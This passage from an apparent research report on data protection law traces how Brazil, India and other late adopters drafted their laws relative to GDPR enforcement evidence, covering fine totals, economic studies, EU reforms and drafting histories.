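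The EU adopted its remedy, Regulation 2025/2518, in November 2025, and it applies from April 2027. A lead authority will normally have to send its draft decision within 15 months, with up to 12 more for complex cases. The Twitter investigation would have overrun the normal limit by a month. Simple cases will go through a lighter procedure with a 12-month limit. The lead authority must also share a summary of the main issues early on, so that other authorities can object before an investigation goes in the wrong direction. Complainants and companies get the same rights to be heard whichever country handles the case, and authorities can close some complaints early if the company has fixed the problem.

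The remedy fits the EU's problem closely, and the EU had years of cases to justify it, but it was less useful to drafters elsewhere. A country with one national authority has no lead-authority problem, and few late adopters belong to a union that divides cases among countries. The Irish experience offers them a simpler lesson, that a regulator needs enough staff, a published procedure, and deadlines for investigations as well as for the steps that follow.

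### What the fine totals count

Two law firms' totals of GDPR fines differ by about €1 billion. *Numbers and Figures* (2026), from CMS, whose tracker many researchers use, records 2,685 fines worth about €6.11 billion up to 1 March 2026. DLA Piper put the total at €7.1 billion in January 2026, according to Decision Marketing's *ICO inaction exposed again as EU GDPR fines top €7bn*.

Most of the gap probably comes from one case. Luxembourg's authority, the CNPD, fined Amazon €746 million in July 2021 over its behavioural advertising, and Luxembourg's Administrative Court annulled the fine on 12 March 2026. The fine is no longer among the ten largest in the figures CMS published in May 2026. CMS's total also rose by only €487.6 million in a year that included a €530 million fine on TikTok, so CMS must have removed a large fine.

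Although the court annulled Amazon's fine, the CNPD (2026) reported that it upheld nearly all the regulator's findings, including that Amazon could not rely on legitimate interests for this advertising. Amazon had already changed its practices by the time of the hearing. The court annulled the fine because the EU's Court of Justice had ruled, after the CNPD's decision, that an authority must consider whether the company was at least negligent. The CNPD must now decide again whether to fine Amazon. For almost five years, anyone abroad who cited the largest GDPR fines as proof of tough enforcement was including one that was later annulled. TikTok is also appealing against its €530 million fine, according to RTÉ's *Ireland remains Europe's top data enforcer with €4bn total fines issued*.

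Official counts include far more fines than public trackers do. GRC Report's *GDPR Enforcement Tops €1.1 Billion in 2025* gives the EDPB's count for that year as 2,161 fines worth €1.145 billion, whereas CMS's tracker added 440 over roughly the same period. Trackers depend on what authorities publish, and many small fines never become public. Germany issued the most fines in 2025 by the official count, with 499, while Spain leads CMS's list by a wide margin, with 1,048 since 2018. CMS also notes that some authorities, such as Sweden's, prefer to advise and reprimand before they fine. A lawmaker who used a public tracker to judge which country enforced the GDPR hardest could easily have picked the country that published the most fines.

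### What researchers measured

Fines show what regulators did but little about whether people or firms changed their behavior. Economists and computer scientists began publishing studies of that question within months. Most compared behavior before and after the GDPR, and the stronger studies added a comparison group of firms or users that the law did not cover.

The first evidence concerned consent banners. *We Value Your Privacy ... Now Take Some Cookies* (Degeling, Utz and colleagues, 2018) tracked popular websites in all 28 EU member states from January 2018. By the end of May, about 62% displayed a cookie notice, up 16 percentage points from January. The paper was published in August 2018, the month Brazil's president signed the LGPD. The count showed that websites had reacted, but it did not measure whether visitors had gained any real choice.

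By January 2020, drafters could read in two studies that consent, as websites collected it, often reflected the banner's design more than the visitor's wishes. Of the early findings, this one had the clearest implication for the wording of a law. Utz, Degeling and colleagues (2019), in *(Un)informed Consent*, varied the banner on a German shopping website with more than 80,000 visitors and found that its position and design strongly affected what people clicked. They estimated that if websites left every option off by default, as the GDPR arguably requires, fewer than 0.1% of visitors would agree to third-party tracking. Nouwens, Liccardi and colleagues (2020), in *Dark Patterns after the GDPR*, examined 680 British websites that used the five most common banner suppliers. Only 11.8% met the minimum conditions the researchers had drawn from the law, such as making refusal as easy as acceptance.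 In their experiment with 40 people, removing the "reject" button from the first screen raised consent by 22 to 23 percentage points.

The first economic estimate of the GDPR's effects appeared in November 2018. Jia, Jin and Wagman, in *The Short-Run Effects of GDPR on Technology Venture Investment*, compared venture deals in the EU with deals in the United States from mid-2017 to September 2018. After the GDPR began to apply, the number of weekly EU deals fell by 17.6% relative to the American ones, and the average deal raised 39.6% less. The study covers only about four months of the GDPR in force, and 2018 was a record year for American venture capital, which would widen any gap. Some of the missing deals may also have only been delayed. The study is weak evidence of lasting damage, but for a year it was almost the only economic evidence available.

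Evidence on market concentration came next. Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg circulated a draft of *Privacy and Market Concentration* by early 2020, and a journal published it in 2023. They recorded which outside companies more than 27,000 leading websites used for services such as advertising and visitor statistics. One week after the GDPR took effect, websites used 15% fewer of these suppliers for visitors from the EU. They tended to keep the biggest, above all Google and Facebook, so concentration among suppliers rose by 17%. Critics of the GDPR often quote these two numbers without mentioning that both changes had disappeared by the end of 2018, except among advertising suppliers, which regulators were watching most closely.

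Aridor, Che and Salz (2020), in *The Economic Consequences of Data Privacy Regulation*, used data from a company that serves online travel sites. The number of consumers the company could observe fell by 12.5% after the GDPR took effect. Those who remained were easier to follow over time and worth more to advertisers, which made up for part of the loss. The likely reason is that privacy-minded users who had previously deleted their cookies, and so looked like a series of new visitors, now refused tracking instead.

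*GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* is a May 2022 working paper by Janssen, Kesler and colleagues, who used data on 4.1 million apps in Google's store between 2016 and 2019. They concluded that the GDPR had driven out about a third of the apps, and that the number of new apps halved in the following quarters. Using an economic model, they estimated that the benefit people get from apps would fall by about a third in the long run. These findings are harder to trust than the comparison with American ventures. An app on sale worldwide faces the GDPR wherever its developer is, so the study has no unaffected group to compare against, and other changes to Google's store in those years are difficult to rule out as causes. Many of the apps that left also had few users. The researchers reply that nobody can tell in advance which obscure app will become popular, so they give much weight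 to the fall in new ones.

The best evidence on ordinary firms did not exist until February 2024. *Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production*, by Demirer, Jiménez Hernández and colleagues, used seven years of records from a large cloud-computing provider. Compared with similar American firms, EU firms cut the data they stored by 26% and their data processing by 15%, which the paper calculated was equivalent to a 20% rise in the cost of data. But holding less data is one of the GDPR's stated aims, so the 26% cut can also count as a success.

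All of these studies measure costs or behaviour, and none puts a value on the privacy that people gained. A government that read them all before legislating would have learned quite a lot about the GDPR's costs but too little about its benefits to weigh the two, and that is still the case.

### Europe's own verdicts

The GDPR requires the European Commission to review the law every four years, beginning in 2020. The first review, *Data protection as a pillar of citizens’ empowerment*, came out on 24 June 2020. According to *Commission report* (2020), a summary by Luxembourg's data protection authority, the CNPD, the Commission concluded that the GDPR had met most of its objectives, though there was some fragmentation between member states. Computer Weekly's *EU judges GDPR an overall success, but changes still needed* reported that the Commission also said it was too early to draw definite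 conclusions or propose changes.

Practitioners were more candid a month earlier in IAPP's *The GDPR at Two* (2020), a collection of short essays. Ruth Boardman, a lawyer, wrote that companies resisted compliance advice by pointing to competitors who ignored the rules without penalty. Marit Hansen, data protection commissioner for the German state of Schleswig-Holstein, wrote that her hopes had "not been fulfilled yet" and named manipulative design among the reasons. Eduardo Ustaran, another lawyer, thought the one-stop-shop was working, somewhat to his surprise. Stephen Wong, then Hong Kong's privacy commissioner, praised the GDPR for returning control to individuals and for its flexible, risk-based approach. His essay is a rare example of a regulator outside Europe judging the GDPR by what had happened since 2018, but it relies on his impressions. He cited greater awareness and changes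 in corporate policy but gave no figures on whether people had more control.

By the second review, on 25 July 2024, the Commission had much more enforcement to report. Authorities had issued more than 6,680 fines worth about €4.2 billion and were receiving over 100,000 complaints a year. The Commission asked for quicker cross-border cases, more consistent interpretation and more help for small firms, but it did not propose to amend the GDPR itself.

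Sixteen months later it did. The Digital Omnibus, which the Commission proposed on 19 November 2025, would amend the GDPR together with the EU's rules on cookies, data sharing and cybersecurity. Rijo (2026), in *Explaining Digital Omnibus*, gives the promised saving as €5 billion by 2029. The main changes to data protection are these:

- Data would not count as personal for an organisation merely because someone else could use it to identify a person.
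- People could accept or refuse cookies with one click and store their choice in the browser, according to the European Parliament's *Simplification of the digital legislative framework*.
- Firms would have simpler duties to assess risks and report breaches, with a single reporting point for the whole EU, as the European Parliament's *The Digital Omnibus Regulation Proposal* records.
- Developers would have clearer grounds for training AI systems on personal data.

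Some of this follows from the evidence. The banner studies had shown for years that repeated consent requests gave people little control, and saving a choice in the browser is a reasonable response. But none of the studies above identified the definition of personal data as the source of the costs, and redefining it would take some data outside the law instead of making the law work better. Turki (2026) reported in *Geplante Änderungen der DSGVO*, for the German site netzpolitik.org, that the Commission had also proposed the package without a full impact assessment. Politics had changed as well, and the evidence that reached the debate was mostly about costs. Mario Draghi's report on European competitiveness came out in September 2024, and in a speech a year later Draghi repeated the estimate that the GDPR had raised the cost of data by 20%.

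Member states then removed the most disputed part, a new definition of personal data. A group led by Germany had the item taken off the Council's agenda in June 2026 to gain more time, according to *Digital Omnibus*, by the Czech industry association AAVIT. The Council of the EU announced an agreed position on 21 October (*Digital rulebook*, 2026). White, in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*, reports that the Council kept the existing definition and added standards for pseudonymised data, in which names have been replaced with codes. The EDPB and the EU's own data protection supervisor had both opposed the redefinition. The Council also backed exceptions from cookie consent for purposes such as counting a site's audience, new safeguards for using sensitive data in AI training, and national reporting points instead of a single European one.

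Parliament has been slower. Its members presented a first draft report on 13 July 2026 (Tar, 2026, *EU lawmakers' first draft sets stage for changes to Digital Omnibus package*). EDRi, a network of digital rights groups that opposes the package, wrote that the draft left out some issues because the political groups disagreed. Negotiations with the Council cannot start until Parliament settles its position, so in late 2026 the GDPR's text was still the one adopted in 2016. The separate part of the package that covers AI rules had moved much faster, with a deal in May and Parliament's approval in June (European Parliament, 2026, *Digital Omnibus on AI*).

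When countries copied the GDPR in 2019 or 2020, the EU was not yet willing to revise it. The EU is now debating how to revise the text that new adopters would be copying.

### What each drafter could have known

The table below lists the date of the final vote on each of six laws and the European evidence that was public by then. The vote is the latest date at which European evidence could have shaped the law. The table leaves out practice under the 1995 Directive, which all six countries could have studied.

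Greenleaf told Swift in 2023 that 42 countries had passed data protection laws since 2017. All of them did so before the cloud-computing study, the Commission's second review and the new rules on enforcement procedure existed. Brazil had the least evidence of any country in the table, because the GDPR had been in force for under seven weeks when it voted. India and Vietnam had the most, so a lack of references to European results is more significant in their records than in Brazil's.

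| Law and final vote | Evidence already public | Not yet public |
|---|---|---|
| Brazil, LGPD, 10 July 2018 | Complaints against Google, but no large fine and no study of effects | The Google fine, which came six months later |
| Singapore, amendments, 2 November 2020 | Google fine; first Commission review; studies of banners, venture deals and website suppliers | The Twitter decision, five weeks later |
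| China, Personal Information Protection Law, 20 August 2021 | Twitter decision; Irish committee's report; Amazon fine, which Amazon had disclosed three weeks earlier | Ireland's first fine above €200 million, two weeks later |
| Indonesia, Personal Data Protection Law, 20 September 2022 | Irish fines on WhatsApp and Meta; app study | Meta's €1.2 billion fine |
| India, DPDP Act, 9 August 2023 | Meta's €1.2 billion fine; more than 2,000 published fines; Commission's proposal for enforcement deadlines | Cloud-computing study; second Commission review |
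| Vietnam, Personal Data Protection Law, 26 June 2025 | Cloud-computing study; second Commission review; TikTok's €530 million fine | Digital Omnibus; final rules on enforcement procedure; annulment of the Amazon fine |

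## Brazil's law, written before the GDPR had been enforced

President Michel Temer signed Brazil's general data protection law, the LGPD, on 14 August 2018, 81 days after the GDPR began to apply. That was too early for Brazilian lawmakers to have learned from GDPR cases. But drafting had started in 2010, so Brazilians had eight years to study practice under the 1995 Directive and, from 2016, the final text of the GDPR. Their use of European law is fairly easy to trace because Brazil's Congress publishes committee opinions and many participants later gave interviews. Data Privacy Brasil's *Memória da LGPD* collects 18 of these interviews.

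### Eight years of drafts

*The Personal Data Architecture of Brazil* (Gaspar, 2025) describes the country's earlier rules as fragmented by sector. The 1990 consumer code let shoppers see and correct the records companies kept on them, a 2011 law gave similar rights over credit registers, and a 2014 law on internet rights restricted sharing users' data with third parties.

In 2010 Brazil's Ministry of Justice drafted a general data protection law and put it online for public comment. *Main innovations of the newest version of the Brazilian Draft Law* (Monteiro and Bioni, 2015) reports that this draft already had a definition of personal data, general principles and a set of individual rights. The European Commission did not propose the GDPR until January 2012, so the basic plan of the Brazilian law can't have come from it. The ministry published a second draft in January 2015, received more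 than 1,500 comments, and released a third that October.

Meanwhile a deputy, Milton Monti, had introduced a much shorter bill in 2012, with 25 articles on six pages. Muchiuti (2022), in *Do RGPD à LGPD*, a master's dissertation on the law's origins, quotes Rafael Zanatta, formerly of the consumer group Idec, as saying that marketing companies had prepared the text and given it to Monti. Observers disagreed on whether the bill met European standards. The digital rights campaigner Joana Varon told a committee of the Chamber of Deputies, the lower house, that it did not conform to the Directive. Her *Considerações sobre o PL 4060/12* (Varon, 2015) also criticised it for falling short of the American regulator's views on data brokers. The following May, another deputy wrote in a formal opinion that the bill was in line with the Directive. A reference to European law in the Brazilian records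 is therefore weak evidence even that the drafters had followed it.

The government sent Congress its own bill in 2016, and a special committee of the Chamber considered both bills. The deputy Orlando Silva was the rapporteur, the member who writes the committee's opinion and revised text. The title of the government's bill gave its aim as the free development of the personality, and Article 1 of the committee's text uses the same phrase.

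| Date | In Brazil | In the EU |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | Ministry of Justice's first draft | Directive in force, GDPR not yet proposed |
| 20 October 2015 | Ministry's third draft | Negotiations on the GDPR still under way |
| 4 May 2016 | Chamber opinion praising Monti's bill | Official publication of the GDPR, the same day |
| 24 May 2018 | Silva's opinion for the special committee | GDPR applies from the next day |
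| 29 May 2018 | Chamber passes the bill | GDPR in force for four days |
| 10 July 2018 | Senate passes the bill | GDPR in force for under seven weeks |
| 14 August 2018 | President signs | GDPR in force for 81 days |

Congress had effectively settled the substance by 29 May, when the Chamber approved the bill in what Idec (2018) called a consensus agreement. In the Senate, Valdir Raupp proposed nine late amendments. According to Senado Federal's *Parecer (SF) nº 64, de 2018* (2018), the economic affairs committee's opinion, the rapporteur Ricardo Ferraço accepted one as a point of wording and refused the other eight because they changed the substance, which a "political decision" ruled out. Such changes would have sent the bill back to the Chamber. The senators therefore made only minor edits, such as replacing the word for "responsible party" with "controller" and correcting a misspelling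 of "pseudonymisation".

### Whom the drafters heard

Silva's work plan for the committee, Câmara dos Deputados' *Roteiro de Trabalho* (2016), proposed studying Brazilian and foreign law and sending missions abroad to identify good practice. The committee had enough time to do this well, and European authorities had been enforcing national versions of the Directive for nearly two decades.

One mission it approved was to a privacy forum in Silicon Valley. European officials also came to Brasília. Câmara dos Deputados' *Seminário Internacional sobre Privacidade e Proteção de Dados Pessoais* (2017), the programme of a two-day seminar in May 2017, lists a member of the European Commission's Legal Service in the session on international legal frameworks. Bruno Gencarelli, the head of the Commission's unit for international data flows, spoke at another seminar on 22 May 2018, two days before Silva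 delivered his opinion, according to its programme (Câmara dos Deputados, 2018). At Silva's invitation, Lima, a law professor at the University of São Paulo, wrote a technical opinion on whether Brazil needed a government body, an agency or self-regulation by industry.

Brazilians also travelled to Europe. Danilo Doneda, a leading Brazilian scholar of data protection, spoke about the planned law at the office of the EU's data protection supervisor in 2015, according to IAPP's *Privacy community mourns death of Danilo Doneda, Brazilian data protection ‘trailblazer’*. Zhang called this kind of long contact socialisation in Japan's case. Some of what Brazil borrowed through such contact is not in the GDPR. Article 2 of the bill names "informational self-determination" as a foundation of the law, a term Germany's Constitutional Court made famous in a 1983 ruling on the census.

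Any of these speakers could have told the committee how European enforcement was going, but in the passages of Silva's opinion that Muchiuti quotes, he makes a commercial argument. Silva considered it "extremely pertinent" that the law should agree with Europe's, because a country that met European standards could attract data processing from there, along with data centres and the large internet companies. He called the European text a Directive, though the 99 articles and 173 explanatory notes he counted in it are the GDPR's, and said it barred transfers to any country without equivalent legislation. In fact, firms could use contract clauses instead, so Silva presented Congress with a stronger incentive than European law created.

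In the Senate, Ferraço wrote that Brazil had lost valuable foreign investment because it had no general law. According to Filipec, Paiva Alves and colleagues (2022) in *Personal Data Protection in Brazil*, he also acknowledged in his opinion that European regulation had strongly inspired the bill, and argued that Brazil stood to gain because many of the bill's models had already been tested abroad.

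The second point is the closest either rapporteur came to claiming that Brazil had learned from results. The GDPR had applied for only about five weeks, so the tests can only have been of the Directive, the national laws under it, or laws outside Europe. Saying that a model has been tested also doesn't establish how well it worked. Neither Muchiuti nor Filipec and colleagues quote a passage in which a rapporteur cites a European fine, judgment or compliance cost. Judging by the drafting record, Brazil looks like a case of emulation and competition for business. It may also have learned something from the Directive, but this is unproven.

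### What Brazil copied and what it changed

The bill that the Chamber sent to the Senate, reprinted in Senado Federal's *Pauta da 23ª Reunião* (2018), closely follows the European model in its definitions. It defines personal data as information about an identified or identifiable person, requires consent to be free, informed and unambiguous, and counts health, religion, union membership and biometric data as sensitive. It also applies to foreign companies that offer goods or services in Brazil or handle data about people there. It leaves police and national security data to separate legislation, much as the EU had put police data in a separate directive.

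Brazil also adopted a lesson Europeans had learned by copying their law. Like the GDPR, the LGPD requires companies to keep records of their data processing and imposes no general duty to notify the authority beforehand. Brazilian drafters may have known why the EU had dropped that duty, but they would have reached the same result by following the newer European text.

The LGPD has 65 articles and is shorter and less detailed than the GDPR. Carrillo and Jackson's *Follow the Leader?* (2022), a study of 20 Latin American countries, found that legislatures across the region tended to adopt the GDPR's elements in more general terms and leave the detail to later regulations.

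The LGPD has ten legal bases, six of which correspond roughly to the GDPR's six. The other four are research, the exercise of rights in legal proceedings, health care, and the protection of credit. The GDPR mentions the first three among its exceptions for sensitive data, but not credit protection. In Europe, a credit bureau that collects repayment records usually has to rely on legitimate interests and show that its interest outweighs the borrower's. In Brazil, it can rely on the credit protection basis, whose wording includes no balancing test.

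This has a good, though circumstantial, domestic explanation that doesn't depend on lawmakers having had evidence from Europe. Brazil already had a law on credit registers, meant to help reliable borrowers get cheaper loans, and the Senate committee adjusted the new basis to expressly include "the pertinent legislation". The association of credit bureaus, the ANBC, signed an industry manifesto on the bill in 2016, and that December the special committee agreed to invite the association's president to a hearing.

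Brazil also wrote examples of legitimate interests into the law, among them supporting and promoting the controller's own activities. These examples could reduce the uncertainty that Saliou noticed between European countries whose laws had identical wording. But Congress added them before any authority had ruled on "legitimate interests" under the GDPR, and a company would welcome a statute that names promotion as a legitimate purpose.

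The LGPD limits a fine to 2% of the company's or group's revenue in Brazil, excluding taxes, and to 50 million reais (about €11 million at the time) per infraction. The GDPR allows up to 4% of worldwide turnover or €20 million, whichever is higher, so its fixed sum raises the limit for small companies, while Brazil's lowers it for large ones. Brazil's cap takes effect once a group's Brazilian revenue exceeds 2.5 billion reais. A group earning 10 billion reais there can be fined at most 50 million, or 0.5% of that revenue, instead of 200 million.

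Lawmakers knew that their limit on fines departed from Europe's, since comparisons such as that of the lawyer Pinheiro (2018) set the two side by side. One of Raupp's amendments would have cut the cap further, to 10 million reais, but Ferraço rejected it as a change of substance, without discussing whether the lower figure was sensible. The committee texts give no reason for the Chamber's choice of 2% or 50 million reais. Business lobbying is a likely cause, but evidence that European fines were excessive is not, because no authority had yet imposed a large one.

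Under the GDPR, public bodies generally need a data protection officer, but a company must appoint one only if its core work involves large-scale monitoring or large-scale use of sensitive data. The LGPD requires controllers in general to appoint one and lets the data protection authority make exceptions. A French bakery with a customer list needs no officer, but under the wording of the 2018 law the same bakery in São Paulo needed one. The reason for this wider duty is unclear, and nobody seems to have argued that European companies had too few officers. The duty may be a side effect of the general style that Carrillo and Jackson describe, in which the statute sets a broad rule and leaves the thresholds to the regulator.

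### An authority vetoed, then rebuilt

The Senate's text created a National Data Protection Authority, the ANPD, with administrative independence, fixed terms for its directors and its own finances, linked to the Ministry of Justice but not subordinate to it. Temer vetoed the authority when he signed the law, which left nobody to supervise compliance. He argued that under the constitution only the president may propose a law creating such a body in the executive branch, and Congress had written this one into the bill.

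On 28 December 2018, days before he left office, Temer himself created the ANPD within the presidency by provisional measure, a decree that takes effect at once but lapses unless Congress approves it. A joint committee, with Silva again as rapporteur, examined the measure and adopted Congresso Nacional's *Parecer (CN) nº 1, de 2019* (2019) in May 2019. The resulting law of July 2019 kept the ANPD inside the presidency but described this arrangement as transitional, and it required the government to reconsider it within two years of the authority's structure taking effect. The government approved that structure in August 2020 and named the first directors in November.

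In June 2022 another provisional measure made the ANPD a special autarchy, a type of Brazilian public body with its own legal personality and no superior in the hierarchy. The Câmara dos Deputados, Brazil's lower house, gave its opinion on the change in *Parecer de Plenário à Medida Provisória nº 1.124, de 2022* (2022), and the change became law that October.

In 2018 the Senate approved much the same design that the 2022 reform adopted, and the 2019 law set the timetable, so the idea did not come from the prospect of an EU adequacy decision. That prospect may have helped the reform pass, because an independent authority is one of the things the European Commission looks for.

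### Market access and pressure at home

Muchiuti interprets the LGPD as a case of the Brussels effect, and this interpretation has more support in Brazil than Schwartz found for it in Japan. Sergio Paulo Gallindo, head of the technology association Brasscom, said that its 2016 manifesto became a reference point for the Chamber's discussions. In a second manifesto, 80 signatories from business, universities and civil society urged the Senate to pass the bill. They described it as consistent with best international practice and associated it with 250 billion reais of investment in digital technology by 2021.

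Fabrício Alves, a former Senate adviser, gave the most direct testimony. He recalled that once the GDPR was in force, the large technology companies decided they would rather have a very similar law in Brazil than another set of different rules, and had their political consultants get the bill moving again. This is almost exactly the sequence Bradford describes, but it is one participant's recollection of other people's motives. Filipec and colleagues found no concrete evidence of such lobbying, though they did not rule it out, since Brazil does not regulate lobbyists and their work leaves few traces.

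Domestic pressure goes back further, as the ministry had begun its draft long before the GDPR. To explain its 2016 bill, the government cited a 2013 United Nations resolution on privacy in the digital age, which Brazil and Germany had introduced after the disclosures about American surveillance. The Pathways Commission (2019), a project based at Oxford, notes that the LGPD tied together Brazil's existing sectoral rules. In March 2018 the press revealed that Cambridge Analytica had harvested the Facebook data of millions of people for political campaigns. The Chamber's seminar that May devoted a session to personal data in elections, with a speaker from Facebook, five months before Brazil's presidential election.

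The scandal and the GDPR's start date came within ten weeks of each other, so the timing of the final votes cannot show how much each contributed. Andriei Gutierrez, who represented IBM in the debate, gave a third reason for the breakthrough. He said industry and civil society had disagreed since the 2010 consultation and reached a compromise only while the bill was in the Chamber.

The handling of the authority is better evidence, because a government that wanted adequacy above all would be unlikely to have put the regulator inside the president's office when the GDPR expressly makes supervisory independence a condition. Market access explains a good deal about why Congress stayed so close to the European text, and perhaps why business came to support a law, but much less about the presidency's later actions or the provisions on credit and fines.

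### Where the ANPD could still learn

Congress left many questions to the ANPD, which began to answer them when there was already plenty of European practice to examine. The regulator is therefore a better place than the legislature to look for evidence that Brazil learned from earlier laws.

The ANPD adopted rules for small organisations in January 2022. They simplify record-keeping, extend some deadlines, and excuse most small businesses from appointing a data protection officer if they give people a way to contact them. Although these changes fit what European studies and the Commission's 2020 review had suggested about burdens on small firms, the ANPD would probably have made them without any European evidence, because Congress had instructed it in 2019 to write simplified rules for small firms and Brazil's constitution favours small businesses generally.

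In February 2023 the ANPD adopted its method for setting sanctions, which grades infractions by seriousness and ties the amount of a fine to the grade. The EDPB had published draft guidelines on calculating fines nine months earlier, and European authorities had by then issued well over a thousand fines. Brazil could have drawn on both, though its fines were capped at 50 million reais, so its problem was rather different from that of regulators fining Meta.

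Two more regulations followed in the summer of 2024. According to ILN's *Data Privacy Paper*, Resolution 18 sets out the role and minimum requirements for data protection officers, and Resolution 19 sets out the rules and safeguards for sending data abroad. The timing suggests that both may have drawn on European experience. In January 2024 the EDPB had reported on a survey of officers across Europe, many of whom lacked resources or had conflicting duties, and Resolution 18 deals with both problems. Resolution 19 provides standard contract clauses, as the EU does. The EU had rewritten its own clauses in 2021, after its Court of Justice struck down the Privacy Shield and questioned whether clauses alone were always enough.

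A 2020 federal decree on regulatory impact analysis requires agencies to map international experience with the problem they are addressing, so references to European practice in the ANPD's supporting papers would not be enough to show that it learned from that practice. Such reviews usually list what other countries require. Better evidence would be an analysis that cited, say, the survey of officers as the reason for the clause on conflicts of interest. Until someone finds that kind of link in the papers, the evidence shows that the ANPD had the opportunity to learn from European experience and that its regulations fit that experience fairly well, but not that the experience shaped them.

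### The adequacy decision of January 2026

The EU began the formal adequacy procedure for Brazil in September 2025, seven years after Brazil passed the LGPD. Digby, Freitas and Eskudlark record in *Mutual adequacy between the EU and Brazil* that the European Commission adopted its decision on 26 January 2026 and the ANPD adopted a matching one for the EU the next day. Data can now move in both directions without further safeguards. MediaLaws' *Brazil and EU mutual adequacy decisions* calls the result the largest area of free and secure data flows in the world.

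The European Commission set out its reasoning in a draft *Commission Implementing Decision* (2025). Under a test set by the EU's Court of Justice, a foreign country must provide protection "essentially equivalent" to the EU's. It need not replicate EU rules point by point, as long as its own methods prove effective in practice. The Commission therefore has to look at supervision and enforcement as well as the statute.

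When the Commission assessed Brazil's system, data protection had been an explicit constitutional right since an amendment of February 2022. The EU had addressed the Chamber about that amendment in a 2019 speech, *PEC sobre proteção de dados pessoais* (União Europeia, 2019). The LGPD protects everyone regardless of nationality, and its territorial scope and definitions of personal data, controller and processor are similar to the GDPR's. In its draft adequacy decision, the Commission noted that later legislation had strengthened the 2018 law, first by creating the ANPD and then by making it independent, and that the ANPD regularly issues binding regulations. The Commission also examined the safeguards on access to data by police and security agencies, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Commission implementing decision on the adequate level of protection of personal data* (2026). The EDPB,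 which must give its opinion on each draft, noted how closely Brazil's framework matched the GDPR, according to Kanstinger's *EU and Brazil Mutually Recognise Data Protection Standards* (2026).

This official finding of convergence shows that Brazil's rules now provide broadly the protection that EU law demands, but the Commission did not need to ask how Brazil arrived at them. A country that copied the GDPR because of its prestige would pass the same test as one that had studied every judgment. Similarity to the GDPR also makes the test easier to pass. If Brazil had concluded from European experience that some GDPR duty did little good and dropped it, adequacy would have been a little harder to obtain.

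Brazil shaped its law for domestic reasons as well as to satisfy the Commission. Japan obtained adequacy partly through rules that protect only data arriving from the EU, whereas Brazil's most important reforms, the constitutional right and the independent authority, also apply to Brazilians. Brazil was able to keep its cap on fines and its separate basis for credit and still obtain adequacy. The adequacy decision that the law's rapporteurs had promised came seven years after the law.

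## India's four drafts, 2018 to 2023

An expert committee gave India's government a report and a draft data protection law on 27 July 2018, according to PRS Legislative Research's *Report Summary on A Free and Fair Digital Economy*. The draft followed the GDPR closely. Brazil's president signed the LGPD eighteen days later, but India's Parliament did not pass the Digital Personal Data Protection Act (DPDP Act) until 9 August 2023. The Act leaves out much of what the committee had taken from Europe. By then there were five years of GDPR cases to study, so India should be among the late adopters most likely to have learned from European enforcement.

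### From the expert draft to the Act

Before 2023 India had only scattered rules on personal data. Under the Information Technology Act of 2000, people could claim compensation if a company's poor security exposed their sensitive data, and some sectors had their own rules. *The Withdrawal of the Proposed Data Protection Law Is a Pragmatic Move* (Burman 2022) traces the general law to a Supreme Court challenge to Aadhaar, the government's biometric identity programme, during which the government assured the judges that it would legislate on personal data. In July 2017 the IT ministry appointed a committee under B.N. Srikrishna, a retired Supreme Court judge, and that August the court declared privacy a fundamental right. India therefore wanted a law for domestic reasons, much as Corning found in Southeast Asia, and then turned to Europe for the text.

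The committee's draft had most of the GDPR's mechanisms, including notice and consent, data portability, impact assessments and an independent authority. It added criminal penalties for some violations. The committee called the controller a "data fiduciary", reasoning that people who hand over personal data have to trust the company, much as a beneficiary has to trust a trustee.

The government consulted for a year and introduced its own bill in December 2019. The bill kept the committee's framework but widened the state's exemptions and let the government make companies hand over non-personal data. A joint committee of Parliament then spent two years reviewing it. Its members wanted to remove the word "Personal" from the title because they thought nobody could reliably separate personal from non-personal data when companies collect both in bulk.

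The government withdrew the bill in August 2022 and published a new draft that November. According to Mondaq's *Lessons learned in data regulation*, the new draft had 30 sections, compared with 98 in the 2019 bill. A revised version reached Parliament on 3 August 2023, and Parliament held the final vote six days later.

Four drafts preceded the Act. Readers can follow seven provisions through all five texts using two comparisons: Surya's PRS brief, *The Digital Personal Data Protection Bill, 2023*, and *A Ready Reckoner on proposed Data Protection laws in India* by SFLC.in, a legal group that works on digital rights.

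| | Expert draft, 2018 | Government bill, 2019 | Joint committee, 2021 | Ministry's draft, 2022 | DPDP Act, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data portability | Yes, unless it would reveal trade secrets or be technically unfeasible | Same | Yes, and trade secrets no longer an excuse | No | No |
| Special categories of data | Sensitive and critical | Sensitive and critical | Sensitive and critical, plus rules on non-personal data | None | None |
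| Data localisation | A copy of personal data stays in India; critical data processed only there | A copy of sensitive data stays in India; same rule for critical data | As in 2019, plus government approval before foreign agencies receive sensitive data | No storage rule; transfers only to countries on a government list | No storage rule; transfers anywhere except countries the government restricts |
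| Criminal penalties | Several offences | One, for re-identifying people in de-identified data | Same | None | None |
| Regulator | Independent authority with power to make regulations | Same | Same, with a broader selection committee | Board that judges cases | Board that judges cases |
| Legitimate interests | No, but "reasonable purposes" under set conditions | Same | Same | Yes, for purposes the government prescribes | No, only a closed list of "legitimate uses" |
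| State security exemptions | Only under a law, if necessary and proportionate | By government order, with safeguards | As in 2019, with a fair, just, reasonable and proportionate procedure | By government notification, with no required safeguards | Same as 2022 |

The sources disagree on two entries. SFLC.in says the 2018 draft relied on financial penalties alone, but Burman identified three clauses that created criminal penalties. SFLC.in also reads the 2022 draft as exempting state bodies by default, whereas PRS Legislative Research's *The Draft Digital Personal Data Protection Bill, 2022* describes an exemption that the government has to grant by notification.

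The Act's "legitimate uses" differ from the GDPR's legitimate interests because they are a fixed list, which includes court orders, medical emergencies, employment, state benefits and data that a person volunteers for a specified purpose. The 2022 draft was closer to the GDPR. Shardul Amarchand Mangaldas' *The Draft Digital Personal Data Protection Bill, 2022* (2022) explains that the draft's clause on "fair and reasonable" purposes let companies rely on their legitimate interests for purposes that the government had prescribed. The Act dropped that clause, so a pizza merchant in Mumbai who wants to advertise a new product to past customers cannot argue that his interest outweighs theirs. He needs their consent, unless they volunteered their addresses for that purpose.

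The Act covers only digital data, so it does not apply to a bakery that keeps its customers' addresses in a paper notebook. If the baker types the list into her phone, she must tell customers what she collects and why, get their consent, keep the list secure and delete it once it has served its purpose. Customers can ask for a summary of their data, have it corrected or erased, and nominate someone to exercise these rights if they die. Unusually for a data protection law, the Act also imposes duties on customers, and one who files a frivolous complaint can be fined up to 10,000 rupees (about $120).

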